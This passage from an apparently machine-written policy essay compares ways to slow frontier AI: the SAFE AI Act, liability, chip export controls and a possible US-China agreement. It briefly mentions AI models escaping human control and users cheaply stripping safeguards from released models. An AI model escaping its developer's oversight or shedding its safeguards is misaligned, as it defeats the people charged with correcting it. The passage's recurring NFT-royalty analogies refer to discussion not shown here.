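- **MONITOR Act.** Sen. Adam Schiff's bill also uses independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet standards set by the government.

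The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. Its regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into developing a model, which could include computing power. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately. The draft has one Republican backer.

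The same draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. In the earlier example, the developer bore only a tenth of the $100 billion damage from an accident, so it would not pay $300 million for a safeguard that made an accident one percentage point less likely. With full liability, the safeguard would be worth $1 billion to the developer, so it would pay for it.

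Liability has less effect on a company that could not pay the full damages. If the developer went bankrupt after losing $25 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $250 million to it, less than it costs. This is the main reason to also have rules that apply before an accident.

Some liability exists already. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, based partly on a California law against computer fraud. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But courts decide who pays for past harm, often years later, and their rulings are hard to predict when the case involves AI models acting on their own.

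In September, Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed a law with many of the same measures as the SAFE AI Act. His proposed law would require these evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing. It would also let the government block risky training and turn Anthropic's 14-day wait into a legal requirement of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei does not support a general pause.

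### Whether the rules would entrench large companies

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that large companies ask for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. An evaluation costs about the same for every developer, so a $30 million bill that would be trivial for a company with tens of billions in revenue could bankrupt a startup.

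Legislators have tried to address this objection by exempting smaller companies. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 scaled its requirements to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill focused only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models.

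Small marketplaces were the first to drop royalties, and a law that exempts small AI developers could similarly let a startup with little revenue and a very capable model escape the rules. A threshold based on computing power closes most of this gap, since a startup that trains a frontier model crosses the threshold before it has earned anything. California uses both revenue and computing power, so a frontier developer with low revenue still has to report on its models and on serious incidents, but does not have to publish a safety framework.

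Large companies may also weaken the laws they help shape. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the bill could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could block stronger rules later. OpenAI backed the earlier, bipartisan version of the FRONTIER Act in September.

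Both complaints can be true, because a company gains from rules that are expensive for newcomers but require little of the company itself. The capture complaint fits the SAFE AI Act less well than it fits Anthropic's October draft. Government evaluators inside a company, liability to outsiders and limits on its growth would mainly burden the leading companies. Such rules might protect them from some competition, but would also take away freedom they now have.

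### Control of chips

A developer that ignores a pledge or moves to another country still needs a very large number of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The designs and machines depend on American technology, so the US government can require a license even for many sales between two foreign companies.

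Withholding chips from developers that have no safety rules resembles writing a royalty rule into the token. A marketplace that isn't on an ERC-721C allowlist can't transfer the NFT, however cheap its trades are. Similarly, a developer with no safety rules gains nothing by promising faster progress if it can't obtain the chips. Neither rule depends on competitors' goodwill, and both deny access by default.

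Chinese developers found a workaround similar to wrapping. They rented computing power from data centers abroad, so the chips never entered China, just as a wrapped NFT stays in place while people trade its substitute. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the use of chips as well as their location. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

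The rule could have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access. The word "significant" could let a developer evade the rule by renting smaller amounts of computing power from many data centers through companies that hide who the customer is.

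The comparison with the token fails once a chip has been delivered. The token's validator checks every transfer for as long as the NFT exists, but a smuggled chip works for whoever holds it. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that a company called Megaspeed allegedly diverted to China. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

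Chinese chips also limit how well the controls work. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so the controls still matter a great deal, but they also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's latest chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models.

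Chip controls cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and users can remove its safeguards cheaply, as with the Zhipu model released in September. The signers of the Paris Call acknowledge the danger of removing safeguards but promise no specific remedy. Developers cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, just as NFT creators could not change collections that predated the Operator Filter.

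The greatest limit of the current chip controls is that they don't enforce safety commitments. A license depends on who will use the chips and where, and an American company can buy them whether or not it tests its models. An ERC-721C allowlist, by contrast, can exclude a marketplace for not paying royalties. To enforce a safety rule through chips, the government would have to make access depend on conduct, for example by denying new chips to a developer that fails an independent audit. It would also need inspectors to discover the failure, because a chip supplier can see a developer's order but not its training runs. ERC-721 token contracts had a similar limitation, since they recorded changes of owner but not sale prices.

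### Whether China would accept limits

A national rule does not bind developers in other countries. The UK's resale royalty was probably too small to drive art sales abroad, but limits on frontier training would cost developers enough to make avoiding them worthwhile. American companies could not easily move abroad, given their staff, data centers and investors, but foreign rivals, most importantly Chinese ones, could catch up while American training was limited.

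There is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the dangers seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

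China's government also has its own reasons to want limits. An AI model that escapes its developer's control would threaten the Party's authority as well as the public. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it might also welcome an agreement that slows its richer rival. Its government can impose rules on Chinese companies faster than Congress can on American ones.

The case against is at least as strong. An agreement that freezes development would preserve the American lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risk. China did not sign the Paris Call, and it has little reason to accept binding limits while the American accord is only "morally binding" and Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Chinese officials may well see safety talks and chip controls as parts of one effort to hold China back.

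Verification is difficult for both countries. Each would have to let the other inspect its largest data centers, or they would need a way to measure the centers' use from outside. The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an inspector who finds one still has to learn what is running there. An agreement could let each country resume training if the other cheated, much as a matching clause lets a company respond to a rival. That threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating before falling far behind.

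The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections and limits on training, though the offer loses value as Huawei's chips improve. An agreement to share warnings about escaped models or attacks on critical systems looks much more likely than one on the pace of development, because neither country would lose its position in the race by sharing warnings.

The table lists the designs roughly from weakest to strongest, although chip controls would be the strongest only if governments tied them to safety.

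| Design | Who is bound | Sanction | Remaining workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Six American companies | Damage to reputation, possible lawsuits over false claims | Low internal standards and a lenient auditor |
| Paris Call | Signers only, without Google or Meta | Damage to reputation | Deciding that an outside evaluation is not "appropriate" |
| Voluntary standards body | Members | Expulsion and the loss of customers who insist on membership | Leaving the body |
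| Standards body with compulsory membership | Every company that sells frontier models in the country | Loss of the right to sell | Using unapproved models internally |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Rewriting the safety framework |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal of the model | Keeping the model out of the EU |
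| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers under US law | Blocked releases, orders to stop, liability for harm | Developing abroad, or racing ahead before the rules start |
| Chip controls | Anyone who needs chips under US control | Refusal of a license, prosecution for illegal sales | Smuggling, Chinese chips and models already released |
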